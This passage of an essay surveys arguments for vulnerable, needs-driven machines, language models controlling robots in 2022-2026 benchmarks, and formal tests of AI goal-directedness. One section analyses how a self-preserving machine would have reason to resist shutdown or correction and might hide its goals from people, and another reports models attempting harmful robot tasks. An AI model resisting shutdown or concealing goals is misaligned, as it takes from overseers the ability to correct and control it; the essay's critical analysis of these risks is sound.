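*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani, Damasio and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious case for machines with needs. It argues that a vulnerable, mortal machine would cope better with new situations and might also come to care for others. The paper sets out two conditions, with names taken from Martin Heidegger. "Being-in-the-world" means that the agent is part of the environment, so events can change its sensors, its motors and even its policy. "Being-towards-death" means that unless the agent works to prevent it, it will drift towards a state in which it can no longer act.

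In most simulations, an agent that dies starts again from the beginning. Christov-Moore and colleagues want an agent for which some losses are permanent. Smashing a glass jar is harder to undo than taking off its lid, and they treat death as the extreme case of something that cannot be undone. An agent that wants to last should therefore preserve its options. They measure these options by "empowerment", which is roughly how much the agent's actions influence what happens next. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach within a given time. An agent that can reach eight states has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. A dead agent can only stay in one state, so it has log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

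From there the argument has four steps:

1. To preserve its options over a long time, an agent needs to know what causes what, and such knowledge carries over to new situations better than fixed responses do.
2. Other agents can widen or narrow its options, so it must understand them too.
3. Cooperation often opens up more options for everyone than conflict does, so helping others to stay capable becomes useful.
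4. The agent has imperfect control even over its own body, so the line between itself and the world isn't fixed. It may come to treat a reliable partner as part of itself.

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite simulations by others and ran no experiments themselves. In one simulation, by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024), agents tried to keep the widest possible variety of future actions and states open. The agents went straight to food when their energy was low and explored freely otherwise, without a separate reward for surviving. This avoids some of the problem with setpoints because the designer specifies no ideal energy level, though the designer still chose variety as the objective.

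When an agent's representation in that study included the states of a simulated pet, the agent also gave up some of its own freedom of action so that the pet could move about more. No one had explicitly instructed the agent to help the pet, but by including the pet's states, the designer had made the pet's mobility count towards the agent's own objective.

Another simulation, by Yoshida and Man (2024), counts against the strongest reading of the argument. Each of two agents had to meet its own needs to survive. Even when an agent could observe its partner's condition, helping emerged only if the partner's unmet need formed part of the agent's own drive.

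Suppose drive is the square of the deficit, as in the earlier example. An agent has a food deficit of 1, its partner has a deficit of 5, and the agent can hand over 2 units of food. Sharing raises the agent's drive from 1 to 9, a loss of 8, and lowers the partner's from 25 to 9, a gain of 16. If the agent's reward ignores the partner, it keeps the food. If its reward includes the partner's gain with a weight of w, it shares when 16w is greater than 8, or w is above one half. Vulnerability does not determine w, and in the simulation where care emerged, the designers had put the partner's need into the agent's drive.

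Christov-Moore and colleagues could answer that real agents depend on each other for longer and in more ways, so they might learn concern for a partner. That is possible, and they predict it in their third and fourth steps, but the simulation shows only that concern works when someone builds it in.

### Did the needs improve performance?

Di Paolo's robots recovered a skill after a disruption that evolution had not prepared them for, and Gonos's robots coped with partly broken sensors. These are improvements in performance that could help a household robot whose camera has been knocked. But the bounds that mattered in Di Paolo's experiment were limits on the activity of artificial cells, so the result supports self-correcting controllers more than it supports robots that need to stay alive.

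Evidence from homeostatic reinforcement learning is harder to interpret. Christov-Moore and colleagues report that in Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023), an agent that chose between policies using its internal bodily state did better than standard designs and than an agent that chose using everything it observed. Its advantage grew in more complex environments. This suggests that a machine that already has needs does better when it chooses its behaviour based on those needs, but it does not show that a robot with needs clears tables better than one without them.

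In the simpler examples, needs changed the agent's priorities, so a hungry agent went to the food and a full one did something else. That can be useful in a robot that must keep itself charged for months without help, but a conventional program can also send a robot to its dock when the battery falls to 20%. A better test of whether robots benefit from needs would be to compare two robots with the same body and training time on chores new to both, one with internal needs and the other instructed to avoid damage and stay charged.

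Robots do have the kind of problem that needs of their own are supposed to solve. In *Online Adaptation of Autonomous Robots*, Baldini (2026) writes that robots remain largely confined to industry and other controlled places because they can't deal with unexpected situations. He argues that it would help if they could change their own behaviour while running. But a robot can change its behaviour just to do an assigned task better, so his argument supports making robots adaptable but doesn't settle whether they need a stake in their own survival.

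### A reason to resist the off switch

A machine that acts to preserve itself has a reason to stop people from switching it off. In the framework of Christov-Moore and colleagues, this follows almost directly from the definitions. A machine that is off can't act, so its empowerment is zero. They also define terminal states from the agent's perspective, so a state can be terminal even if outside help could restore the agent. The machine may therefore still have a reason to prevent a shutdown when its owner intends to switch it on again tomorrow.

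Homeostatic reinforcement learning does not always give an agent a reason to resist being switched off. Under Keramati and Gutkin's formula, an agent whose needs are all met has D₀ = 0, so its future rewards cannot total more than zero. If being switched off only ends the rewards, the agent loses nothing. An agent with a deficit of 5 could still gain up to 25 by eating, so it has a reason to delay the shutdown until it has eaten. If the designer keeps counting unmet needs while the machine is off, or adds a penalty for dying, even an agent whose needs are met has a reason to resist. The way a designer scores being switched off can therefore matter as much as whether the machine has needs.

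Sims also worries that a machine with self-concern might hide its immediate goals from people, much as animals feign death or disguise themselves to survive. Its continued functioning might also conflict with someone's well-being, for example if the machine and the person need the same resources. He asks but does not answer how designers could prevent this without destroying the self-concern they set out to create.

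Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a machine motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but reply that a powerful machine with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. They argue that a vulnerable machine would learn from experience to avoid actions that can't be undone, depend on the same environment as people do, and have motives that people could understand. It might then accept correction because it shared people's priorities.

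The point about irreversible actions is the most promising, although for the machine its own shutdown is one of them. Shared vulnerability is a weaker basis for trust, since people share it and still fight over food and land as well as cooperate. Much of the argument also values helping others because they are useful to the helper. Christov-Moore and colleagues list care for the elderly among the intended jobs for such machines, but a bedridden woman may have very little to offer a robot that gets its electricity and repairs from the care home. If the robot has enough charge to lift her or return to its dock, but not both, its need for power gives it a reason not to lift her.

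## Language models in control of robots, 2022 to 2026

Robots got noticeably better at following household instructions between 2022 and 2026. The best-known improvements came when engineers connected robots to networks that had learned from text, pictures and recordings of people steering robot arms, and then told the robots what to do. These improvements did not depend on giving robots the kind of needs that Sims or Man and Damasio wanted to build. If learning about the world requires the kind of agency animals have, this approach should have hit a limit early.

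### The argument that learning requires acting

In *Free Agents*, the source of the Big Think essay on general intelligence, the neurogeneticist Mitchell (2023) argues that nobody can learn what causes what just by watching. For example, night always follows day, but day doesn't cause night. To find out whether X causes Y, someone has to prevent X and see whether Y still happens.

Watching people could mislead a household robot. Suppose it has videos of people carrying 100 full glasses and 100 half-full ones, mostly using two hands for the full ones.

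| Grip | Full glasses | Half-full glasses | Spills in the videos | Expected spills if people carried all 200 this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hands | 18 of 90 spill | 0 of 10 spill | 18 of 100 | 20 of 200 |
| One hand | 4 of 10 spill | 9 of 90 spill | 13 of 100 | 50 of 200 |

Holding a glass in two hands makes a spill less likely, but in the videos two-handed glasses spill more often (18%, against 13% for one hand) because people use two hands when the glass is full. Statisticians write the two-handed spill rate in the videos as P(spill | two hands) = 0.18. They write the rate when someone imposes that grip regardless of the glass as P(spill | do(two hands)) = 0.10. A robot could measure this second rate directly by trying both grips on randomly chosen glasses.

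Mitchell concludes that systems that only receive data won't reach general intelligence. He thinks general intelligence may require a body, although software acting in a simulated environment might be enough.

Someone does have to intervene, but it needn't be the learner. A medical student can learn that a vaccine works by reading a published trial, without vaccinating anybody. A robot could also work out the right answer from the videos if it knew to note how full each glass was, and it could get that hint from text. Language models also fit Mitchell's description less well than they did in 2023, because companies now train them partly by trial and error on tasks such as programming, where a model runs code and receives the result. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, still denies that language models have goals.

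The classic animal evidence comes from an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark and put each pair in a lit carousel for about three hours a day. One kitten walked while its partner rode in a small gondola, which a linkage moved through the same turns. Both saw much the same things, but only the walker changed its view by its own steps. The walkers later stretched out their paws when a surface came near and avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass over a drop. The riders generally did neither at first, but caught up after two days of moving freely in a lit room.

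Ten pairs is a small sample, and the riders may have failed for more than one reason. A rider's walking did not change what it saw, so it may have learned to ignore its eyes when it moved. The tests also measured whether kittens could guide their movements by sight, which is much narrower than understanding causes. For robots, the most important limit is that Held and Hein varied who produced the movement, not who chose its purpose, and the carousel took neither kitten to a destination. A robot arm that moves a cup on someone's orders produces the changes its camera records, just as the walking kitten produced the changes it saw.

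### The layers of a robot that follows instructions

Brooks's can-collecting robot had reflexes but no planner. A typical robot that takes instructions in words now has a planner as its top layer, and its layers run at very different speeds.

| Layer | What goes in | What comes out | Usual pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | The request and camera images | A next step, such as "pick up the rag" | Seconds per step |
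| Pretrained policy | That step and camera images | Movements of the gripper or legs | From a few to about 200 a second |
| Joint controller | Target and measured joint angles | Motor force | Often hundreds of times a second or more |

The bottom layer is closed-loop control, in which each command depends on a fresh measurement of what the last one did. A common rule for one joint is

τ = k(q* − q) − c q̇

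where τ is the turning force the motor applies, q* the target angle, q the measured angle and q̇ the speed of the joint. The constant k sets how hard the motor pulls towards the target, and c acts like friction and stops the joint from overshooting. If a cup is heavier than expected and the arm sags, q falls behind q* and the force rises within milliseconds. Nothing in this layer represents the cup.

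Researchers combined the two upper layers in 2022. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes SayCan, a system that Google researchers released that April. A language model broke a request into small steps, and separate software carried them out. To choose a step, SayCan multiplied two numbers: the language model's estimate of how likely the step was to help, and the robot's chance of succeeding at it from where it stood. Suppose someone asks the robot to clean up a spill. "Pick up the rag" might score 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.1 for feasibility, because no rag is within reach, for a product of 0.06. "Go to the cupboard" might score 0.3 and 0.9, for a product of 0.27, so the robot goes to the cupboard first.

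In Code as Policies, also from 2022, the language model wrote a short program that called ready-made functions for seeing and moving. Both systems could plan more than they could carry out. A language model could easily identify a rag as better than a placemat for a spill, but picking up the rag was harder.

### Policies that learned from demonstrations

Google announced RT-2 in July 2023. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) compares it to the arrival of GPT-3 in language. Google's researchers took a model that could already process text and images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, so that it output numbers for the position and rotation of a gripper. This kind of model is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. The largest version of RT-2 was the most capable, but it issued only one to three commands a second.

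Later VLAs got round this by being smaller and producing movements in chunks. Understanding Robots reports that π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, takes 73 milliseconds to compute one second of movement. A longer chunk gives the network more time to compute the next one, but the robot also goes longer without using new camera images.

The performance of the best VLAs depends heavily on the test. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, a VLA called MolmoAct succeeded 86% of the time. On RoboDojo, a simulated set of 42 more varied tasks, the best of 40 public trained policies averaged 19% in September 2026. A good VLA can stay useful for at least a year. According to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), π0.5, from April 2025, was the basis of the top two entries in that year's BEHAVIOR challenge, a contest in simulated housework,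 and of the paper's own entry a year later.

VLAs can also take steps that their instructions leave out. The startup Generalist asked its GEN-1.5 model to put a block in a bowl covered with a sheet of paper, and the robot first took the paper off. Removing the paper served the assigned goal, so it doesn't show initiative.

These networks are an awkward case for Mitchell because they learn from action, but only by copying human operators during training. They resemble a gondola kitten that also received a record of every step its partner took. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) says that such models remain limited by the bodies and situations in their training data, which fits his worry about generalisation. But this limitation is not evidence that more agency is the remedy, since more varied data might also work.

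### What Anthropic found when language models took the controls

A language model that has read a great deal about physics and everyday objects might be able to control a robot directly. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Claude plays robotics* for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They gave twelve models from five providers control of several systems: simple ones such as a pole to balance, a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints, a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, a simulated arm with seven joints, and a real four-legged Unitree Go2.

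The models controlled these bodies in four ways:

| What the model does | Result |
|---|---|
| Sets forces or gripper movements step by step | At most 5.5% of arm tasks completed |
| Writes a program that then runs by itself | The best programs balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds |
| Trains a small network by reinforcement learning | Some competent policies, but mostly worse than written programs on the toy tasks |
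| Directs a pretrained policy | Simple navigation, and far more arm tasks completed |

Claude Mythos Preview had the highest overall score, 0.389, and the older Claude Opus 4 had the lowest, 0.115. The score is a normalised average over bodies, tasks and methods, so it doesn't mean the best model succeeded 38.9% of the time. It is mainly useful for comparing one generation of models with the next.

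Speed was the most obvious obstacle. Keeping a legged robot upright would take a command about every 12 milliseconds. Without extended reasoning, the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is at least 200 times too slow. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulated world while a model computed its next move, so the locomotion results show what the models could do if they were fast enough. Even with this help, no model ever got the humanoid up from a collapsed position.

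Speed can't explain the arm results in the same way, because an arm bolted to a table doesn't fall over while it waits. The models received camera images and readings from force sensors in the gripper, and they chose each movement. Each model made 200 attempts at LIBERO tasks, and the best succeeded in 11 of them (5.5%). Newer models were more likely to reach and touch the right object, but they usually failed later, when grasping or placing it.

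The language models also supervised MolmoAct, which proposed each movement for them to accept, change or replace. They all did much better this way than on their own, but worse than MolmoAct without a supervisor. Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, lowered MolmoAct's performance more than some weaker Claude models did because it overruled good proposals too often. Berman and colleagues then devised three tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone. The better supervisors helped on these tasks, but only Mythos Preview solved a sizeable share. With 36 attempts per model, this evidence is only suggestive, but it makes sense that a planner would help most on tasks the trained model cannot do alone.

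For navigation, the models steered the four-legged robot through a pretrained walking policy. The best score over eleven tasks was 54 out of 100. Models could cross a room to a marked table but lost track of where they were. Every model did better when given the robot's compass heading in degrees. In one task, a model had to plan a route down an L-shaped hallway from a map and then walk it without a camera. Practice helped a lot, and Mythos Preview did well after a single example. Neither it nor Opus 4.7 finished a longer course, even after twenty practice runs, which suggests they had learned the short route rather than how to plan routes.

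On the real Go2, Claude Opus 4.6 judged a small bin to be safely to one side, then steered the robot into it, and the robot dragged the bin along by one leg for a couple of metres. Another company's model steered towards a glass door because the target table was reflected in it. No model completed a lap of the office corridors with any set of aids the researchers tried.

### Fetching a ball, and using robots as tools

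Language models do much better when the job is to get a robot working. In August 2025, Anthropic asked two teams of employees, none of them roboticists, to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, and only one team had Claude's help. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the steps with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, approved commands and told it when to go on to the next task. Opus 4.7 took under ten minutes on the four tasks that both human teams had finished, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it.

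Opus 4.7 could not get the robot dog to fetch the ball, the one task that needed quick correction. It got the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball roughly towards home, but it didn't correct well when the ball rolled off course. The human teams had also failed to write a program for this, although people with a hand controller and some practice nudged the ball home. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked.

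Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, argues that a language model can use a robot as a tool, much as a puppeteer uses a puppet, just as it can already use a calculator, a search engine or a computer. Until now, making a robot smarter has meant building a model for that type of robot and running it on board, which is slow. A model in the cloud could control any connected arm, car or microscope, perhaps after only a software update. Isola admits that specialised systems still perform far better, but he expects his approach to bring intelligence to ordinary devices sooner, including through hackers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*, describes a standard that Anthropic released that August for connecting language models to laboratory and factory equipment.

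A robot controlled by a language model seems an unlikely candidate for animal agency. The mouse's brain and body developed together and live or die together, whereas Isola's model could switch bodies between two sentences. The model's goals come from whoever is typing, so much so that two leading models attempted 158 of 160 dangerous tasks, excluding a test with a baby doll, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*.

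### Newer models, September to November 2026

Anthropic's figures for direct control went out of date within two months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and Understanding Robots reports that Astra succeeded 95% of the time on a real task, placing a block in a bowl, compared with 5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger test on RoboDojo. Astra chose every target position for two simulated arms, and ordinary geometric software turned those targets into joint movements, with no trained policy in between. Astra averaged 22.5% success over 2,100 attempts, ahead of all 40 trained policies. The older GPT-5.5 averaged 0.9% with the same equipment. The table compares Astra with DM0.5, the best trained policy.

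| Kind of task | Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |

Astra arranged blocks to solve equations in 40% of attempts, while no trained policy scored above zero. But it never inserted the tubes into a rack, which the best policy did 59% of the time. It also knocked over its block tower while reaching for the next block. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* points out that a few more precision tasks would have put another model first. Astra's lead is also less certain because it received a written description of each task and the trained policies did not.

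*Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same split in four models from three companies. Astra scored 0.99 out of 1 for following instructions. In general manipulation, the four models scored 0.39 to 0.47, while the trained policies on the same leaderboard scored 0.63 to 0.66. All four models scored zero at stacking bowls, mostly because the gripper kept slipping off the rim until the allowed steps ran out.

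Some results favour direct control over programming. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) had Astra write a conventional program for a real two-armed robot that had to find a named object and put it in the right container. The program succeeded in 30% of 20 scenes, and Astra succeeded in 90% when it steered the arms itself. Programs failed on oddly shaped things such as clamps, because Astra had to foresee every case when writing them. The test is small, and it comes from a company that sells data for training AI, but the explanation is plausible. It partly fits what Mitchell would predict, that a system that looks again after each movement copes with surprises better than one that follows fixed instructions, but Toropov still set the purpose of the movement.

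The most demanding test so far is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), published on November 25. It gave nine models control of a simulated humanoid's whole body and set them ten household and factory tasks. Each model had five practice attempts per task, kept the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 71 points out of 100, and fully succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. All nine models walked to the goal every time without moving the packages in the way. But in 90 attempts, they put a total of five dishes in the dishwasher rack and no laundry in the washing machine.

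Laurente-Ticong explains in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that a separate controller kept the robot balanced, so its success at walking doesn't overturn Anthropic's finding that language models could not get a humanoid to its feet. Laurente-Ticong also reports that in every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms and didn't use its fingers.

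### Would a goal of its own have helped?

These robots went from planning clumsily to doing passable kitchen work in four years, though no one gave them an animal's needs. That counts against the strong claim that robots can do nothing useful in an open setting without goals of their own. Testing the weaker claim, that such goals would fix the remaining failures, requires examining each failure separately.

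Giving a robot needs such as hunger would not make it faster. Language models are slow because each answer takes a great deal of computation, often in a distant data centre, and competing goals would add to that computation. Faster lower layers of control help far more. In a test described in *VICTR* (2026), Astra wrote a program that sent 30 position targets a second to the robot, while Astra planned only one to three seconds at a time. Laurente-Ticong describes a change to Astra's control tools that let it send several commands without waiting for a new answer each time. With the same model, real arms stood three bottles upright in 10 of 10 attempts, up from 5. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the cost fell from about $164 to $13 an attempt.

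Spatial memory offers the strongest case for robots having their own goals. A mouse explores a pantry without any immediate need, so it already knows the way out when a cat arrives. A robot that moves only on request gets lost because it has never explored its surroundings. But exploring can be an assigned goal too. One of Anthropic's navigation tasks told the model to roam an arena and then answer questions about its layout, and Artificial Analysis gave every model time to practise. More often, the models couldn't use what they had seen, a problem that goals of their own would not by themselves have fixed. When Berman and colleagues deleted most of a model's record of an attempt with the arm, leaving the first ten exchanges and the last few, performance barely changed for most models.

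Motor skill needs practice, as the kittens suggest, and practice is compatible with any goal. Huang and colleagues blame most manipulation failures on a poor understanding of how objects can be handled, and explicit advice on where to hold a pot helped. *VICTR* suggests that Astra might gain more from its own earlier attempts, if told which had worked, than from watching demonstrations. If so, that would support the view that learning requires acting, but the robot could make those attempts on orders.

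In an extra trial with a breakable dish, seven of the nine humanoid controllers broke it at least once, although their instructions said it was fragile. Someone who favors vulnerable machines could argue from this that a machine that could break would perhaps take more care with fragile things. But clumsiness explains the result just as well, because the same models could hardly get an unbreakable dish into the rack. Careful handling may not require a personal stake either, since a good waiter avoids dropping plates that aren't his.

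### The tasks nobody has tested

In all these tests, the robot is given a task at the start. An attempt ends when the robot finishes the task, runs out of steps or is stopped by someone, and a person or a program then resets everything for the next attempt. In RoboDojo, Astra could make up to 100 model calls per attempt by default. The BEHAVIOR challenge is also a simulation that supplies the task. It covers 100 kinds of housework, and the entry built on π0.5 handed 14 of them to an agent running on Astra.

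Nobody has published a trial in which a language model runs a robot in an ordinary home for three months with only the instruction to keep the place in order. The robot would have to notice that the milk has gone off, leave a half-finished jigsaw alone, remember in March where somebody put the spare fuses in January, and choose between mopping and recharging when it can't do both before the family comes home. Chai and Railton's task of keeping a family supplied with food is of the same kind, and so is running a laboratory over a holiday, when a freezer may fail at night and there is no one to ask.

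An unsupervised robot would also have to look after its body. In the tests with harmful tasks, 25 of 300 trials ended because an arm overheated, and somebody presumably let it cool down. Without supervision, the robot would need at least a rule that makes it rest a hot joint. Whether such a rule amounts to a need is the old question about setpoints, but over three months the robot would meet many such problems, including some its designer had not anticipated.

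Long unsupervised work is therefore the best remaining place to look for a benefit from robots having their own goals. But an assigned goal might be enough there too, because a capable system told to "keep the place in order" might work out that it needs to mop, recharge and cool down. Roboticists will not be able to test this soon. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from the field's main academic conference in November 2026, calls general-purpose robots a long way off and quotes a roboticist who thinks building a perfect robot brain would be only about a fifth of the work.

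## Tests of whether AI agents pursue goals, 2022 to 2026

The robot trials measured how often a language model finished an assigned task. A model can fail because it lacks the skill or because it doesn't pursue the goal very hard, and the success rate doesn't show which. Some researchers doubt that language models pursue goals at all. The best known is Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning.

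### Sutton's squirrel and Karpathy's ghosts

In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that language models learn from text people wrote, so they learn what a person would say in a given situation, not what will happen in the world afterwards. During an ordinary conversation, they get no feedback on whether their answers are right. Sutton follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in treating intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel suggested that a language model's goal is to predict the next fragment of text, Sutton replied, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world."

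He thinks a squirrel is a better model of intelligence. It tries things, sees what happens and keeps learning all its life, whereas a language model starts by copying examples. He said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language as a thin layer on top.

Patel objected that language models do form expectations, since a model will give a prediction if asked what the user will probably say next. Sutton granted this but said that the model won't be surprised if the user says something else, meaning that the mismatch won't change the model. Patel then pointed to models that abandon a failing approach halfway through a maths problem, and to a model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which he said surely had the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton partly agreed. He said that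 a model can have the goal of finding a proof because people "in some way" give it that goal, but that the physical world is different because a system there has to learn what its actions cause.

This concession is hard to limit to mathematics. A coding agent that runs a program and reads the error message also has a goal someone gave it, and it finds out from the computer whether it has succeeded. Sutton's remark about not changing the world fits a model in its first stage of training, when it only reads, but not an agent whose output deletes a file or closes a gripper.

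*Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, contrasts how animals and AI systems acquire their abilities. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes because evolution has already supplied much of what its brain needs. It could never do this if it had to start from random twitches. AI companies can't rerun evolution, so they first train their systems on a vast amount of human text, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution", and then add trial-and-error training. He calls the results ghosts because they are imperfect replicas distilled from people's documents. Further training might make them more like animals, or they might remain as different from animals as planes are from birds. Karpathy later said, in a remark quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, that developers should try to make them a bit more animal-like.

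Patel wrote after the interview that Sutton's categories aren't mutually exclusive, and that there is no sharp line between imitation and reinforcement learning. A child who copies a word, gets it wrong and tries again is doing some of both. The zebra example supports Patel, since it shows that an animal can learn from experience without learning everything that way. But Karpathy's distinction doesn't settle whether Sutton is right about goals, because a creature with inborn skills could have goals or lack them, and so could a ghost.

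### What Sutton's complaint combines

In his complaint, Sutton conflates having a goal with learning during use, but a system can do one without the other. The squirrel also differs from a language model in having its own rewards.

His remark about surprise concerns learning during use. In temporal difference learning, a method he invented, a system keeps an estimate V of how well things will go from its current situation, s. After each step it computes an error:

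δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the system has just received, s′ is the new situation and γ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 0.5, captures a bishop and then raises the estimate to 0.7. The game isn't over, so r is 0, and if γ is 1 the error δ is 0.2. Long before the game ends, the program becomes more likely to make such captures. In this method, δ is the surprise, and the system learns from it. Companies normally stop adjusting a language model's network before they release it, so nothing a user says can produce a surprise that the model learns from in this way.

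| | Squirrel | Language model trained only on text | Language model after reinforcement training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a goal | Yes | No, according to Sutton | Yes, an assigned one, such as passing a program's tests |
| Learns during use | Yes | Only from the text in front of it | Only from the text in front of it |
| Has rewards of its own | Yes, though evolution shaped them | No | No, engineers choose them |

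Reinforcement learning therefore supplies a goal but changes nothing else in the table. Whether a model that learns only from the text in front of it really learns depends partly on how "learning" is defined. Karpathy mentions files in which a model keeps notes for later sessions. A coding agent that writes down on Monday that a certain test always fails can skip it on Tuesday, although its network hasn't changed. In any case, a system can have a goal without lasting learning, just as a man who can't form new memories may still put the kettle on because he wants tea.

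Sutton doesn't require that an agent's rewards be its own. He told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary. It is winning for a chess program and perhaps getting nuts for a squirrel. He would add a reward for understanding the environment better, but a designer could write that one too. His argument against language models therefore doesn't support giving machines needs, since a robot that learned all day from a reward its owner had chosen would meet his main demands.

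### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed a formal test of agency in *Discovering Agents*. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. A rock of the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as a valve does, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

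Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle of three squares, with cheese on the left or the right square. The mouse chooses a direction, but there is ice, and it may slip the opposite way. If p is the chance that it goes where it chose and q is the chance that the cheese is on the right, its chance of getting the cheese by choosing right is:

P(cheese | right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

| Chance of going where it chose (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left |
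|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

An experimenter changes p and q, gives the mouse enough trials to notice the change, and records which side it chooses. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side, a mouse whose goal is to get the cheese should start choosing the side without it, whereas a mouse that just runs towards the smell would not.

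The method can also separate a goal from a means. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adjust to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

A thermostat fails the test because it would still turn the device on in a cold room if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most trained policies the same way. A policy that no longer learns will keep doing what used to work, while the training process would have produced a different policy for a different world. On this account, much of the goal-directedness of simple systems comes from whatever made them.

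Language models complicate this verdict. Kenton and colleagues observe that people are easy to test because an experimenter can tell them that their actions now have different effects. An experimenter can tell a language model the same thing. A coding agent told that the "delete" command now only archives files may well use it more freely, with no change to its network. If someone swapped the left and right motors of a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, the robot would probably keep reaching the wrong way until engineers retrained the model. Di Paolo's simulated robots, which slowly recovered after he swapped their sensors, come closer to passing the test than that model does.

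### How much better does a goal predict than chance?

Dennett's view that it makes sense to ascribe goals to a system when they help to predict its behaviour leaves open how much they must help. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a number, which they call maximum-entropy goal-directedness. One computes it as follows:

1. Choose a possible goal and express it as a utility, a number U for each outcome.
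2. Work out how a system pursuing that goal would behave at every level of competence, from random to perfect, assuming nothing else about it.
3. Find the level of competence that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Subtract how well pure chance would have predicted the same behaviour.

For a single decision, the second step gives the probability of each action a as

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU)

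where the sum runs over all available actions. β stands for competence. At zero every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain.

Take a mouse that can go towards the cheese, for a utility of 1, or away from it, for a utility of −1. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The value of β that fits is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10, and the score is

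0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 = −0.095 − 0.230 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37

The unit is the nat, which measures information with natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.37 |

In the last row, a mouse that avoids cheese nine times in ten scores as high as one that seeks it nine times in ten, which looks odd. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score measures how unlikely the mouse's record with cheese is to be an accident. They add that anyone who dislikes the result can make the score for avoidance negative.

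One test of the measure used a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where the agent had to reach a corner without falling off a cliff while the wind sometimes blew it a square too far. As the agent's moves became more random, the score fell towards zero. The score also fell when the target area was larger, even though the agent still played perfectly, because more ways of behaving counted as success and success was therefore weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing a goal.

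This measure and the test in *Discovering Agents* can give different results. A thermostat that turns the heater on whenever the room is cold and off whenever it is warm does exactly what a perfect pursuer of a warm room would do, so it would get the maximum score of 0.69 per decision. It still fails the *Discovering Agents* test, because it wouldn't adapt to a heater that cools. MacDermott and colleagues recognise that their score describes behaviour only in observed situations, and that a goal that predicts behaviour well in those situations may predict it badly in others.

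The choice of outcome to measure matters just as much. Any system that behaves consistently is perfectly goal-directed towards producing its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little about its goals. The method also requires running different policies in the same environment, which is easy in a grid world but very hard in a real kitchen.

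### Do language models try as hard as they can?

A model that builds a poor tower out of blocks may be bad at measuring blocks, or it may be good at measuring them and not bother. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to tell these apart. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available capabilities for a given goal:

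GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result random choices would give, and R* is the result the model would get if it used its skills fully. A score of 1 means the model did as well as its skills allowed, even if the result wasn't very good.

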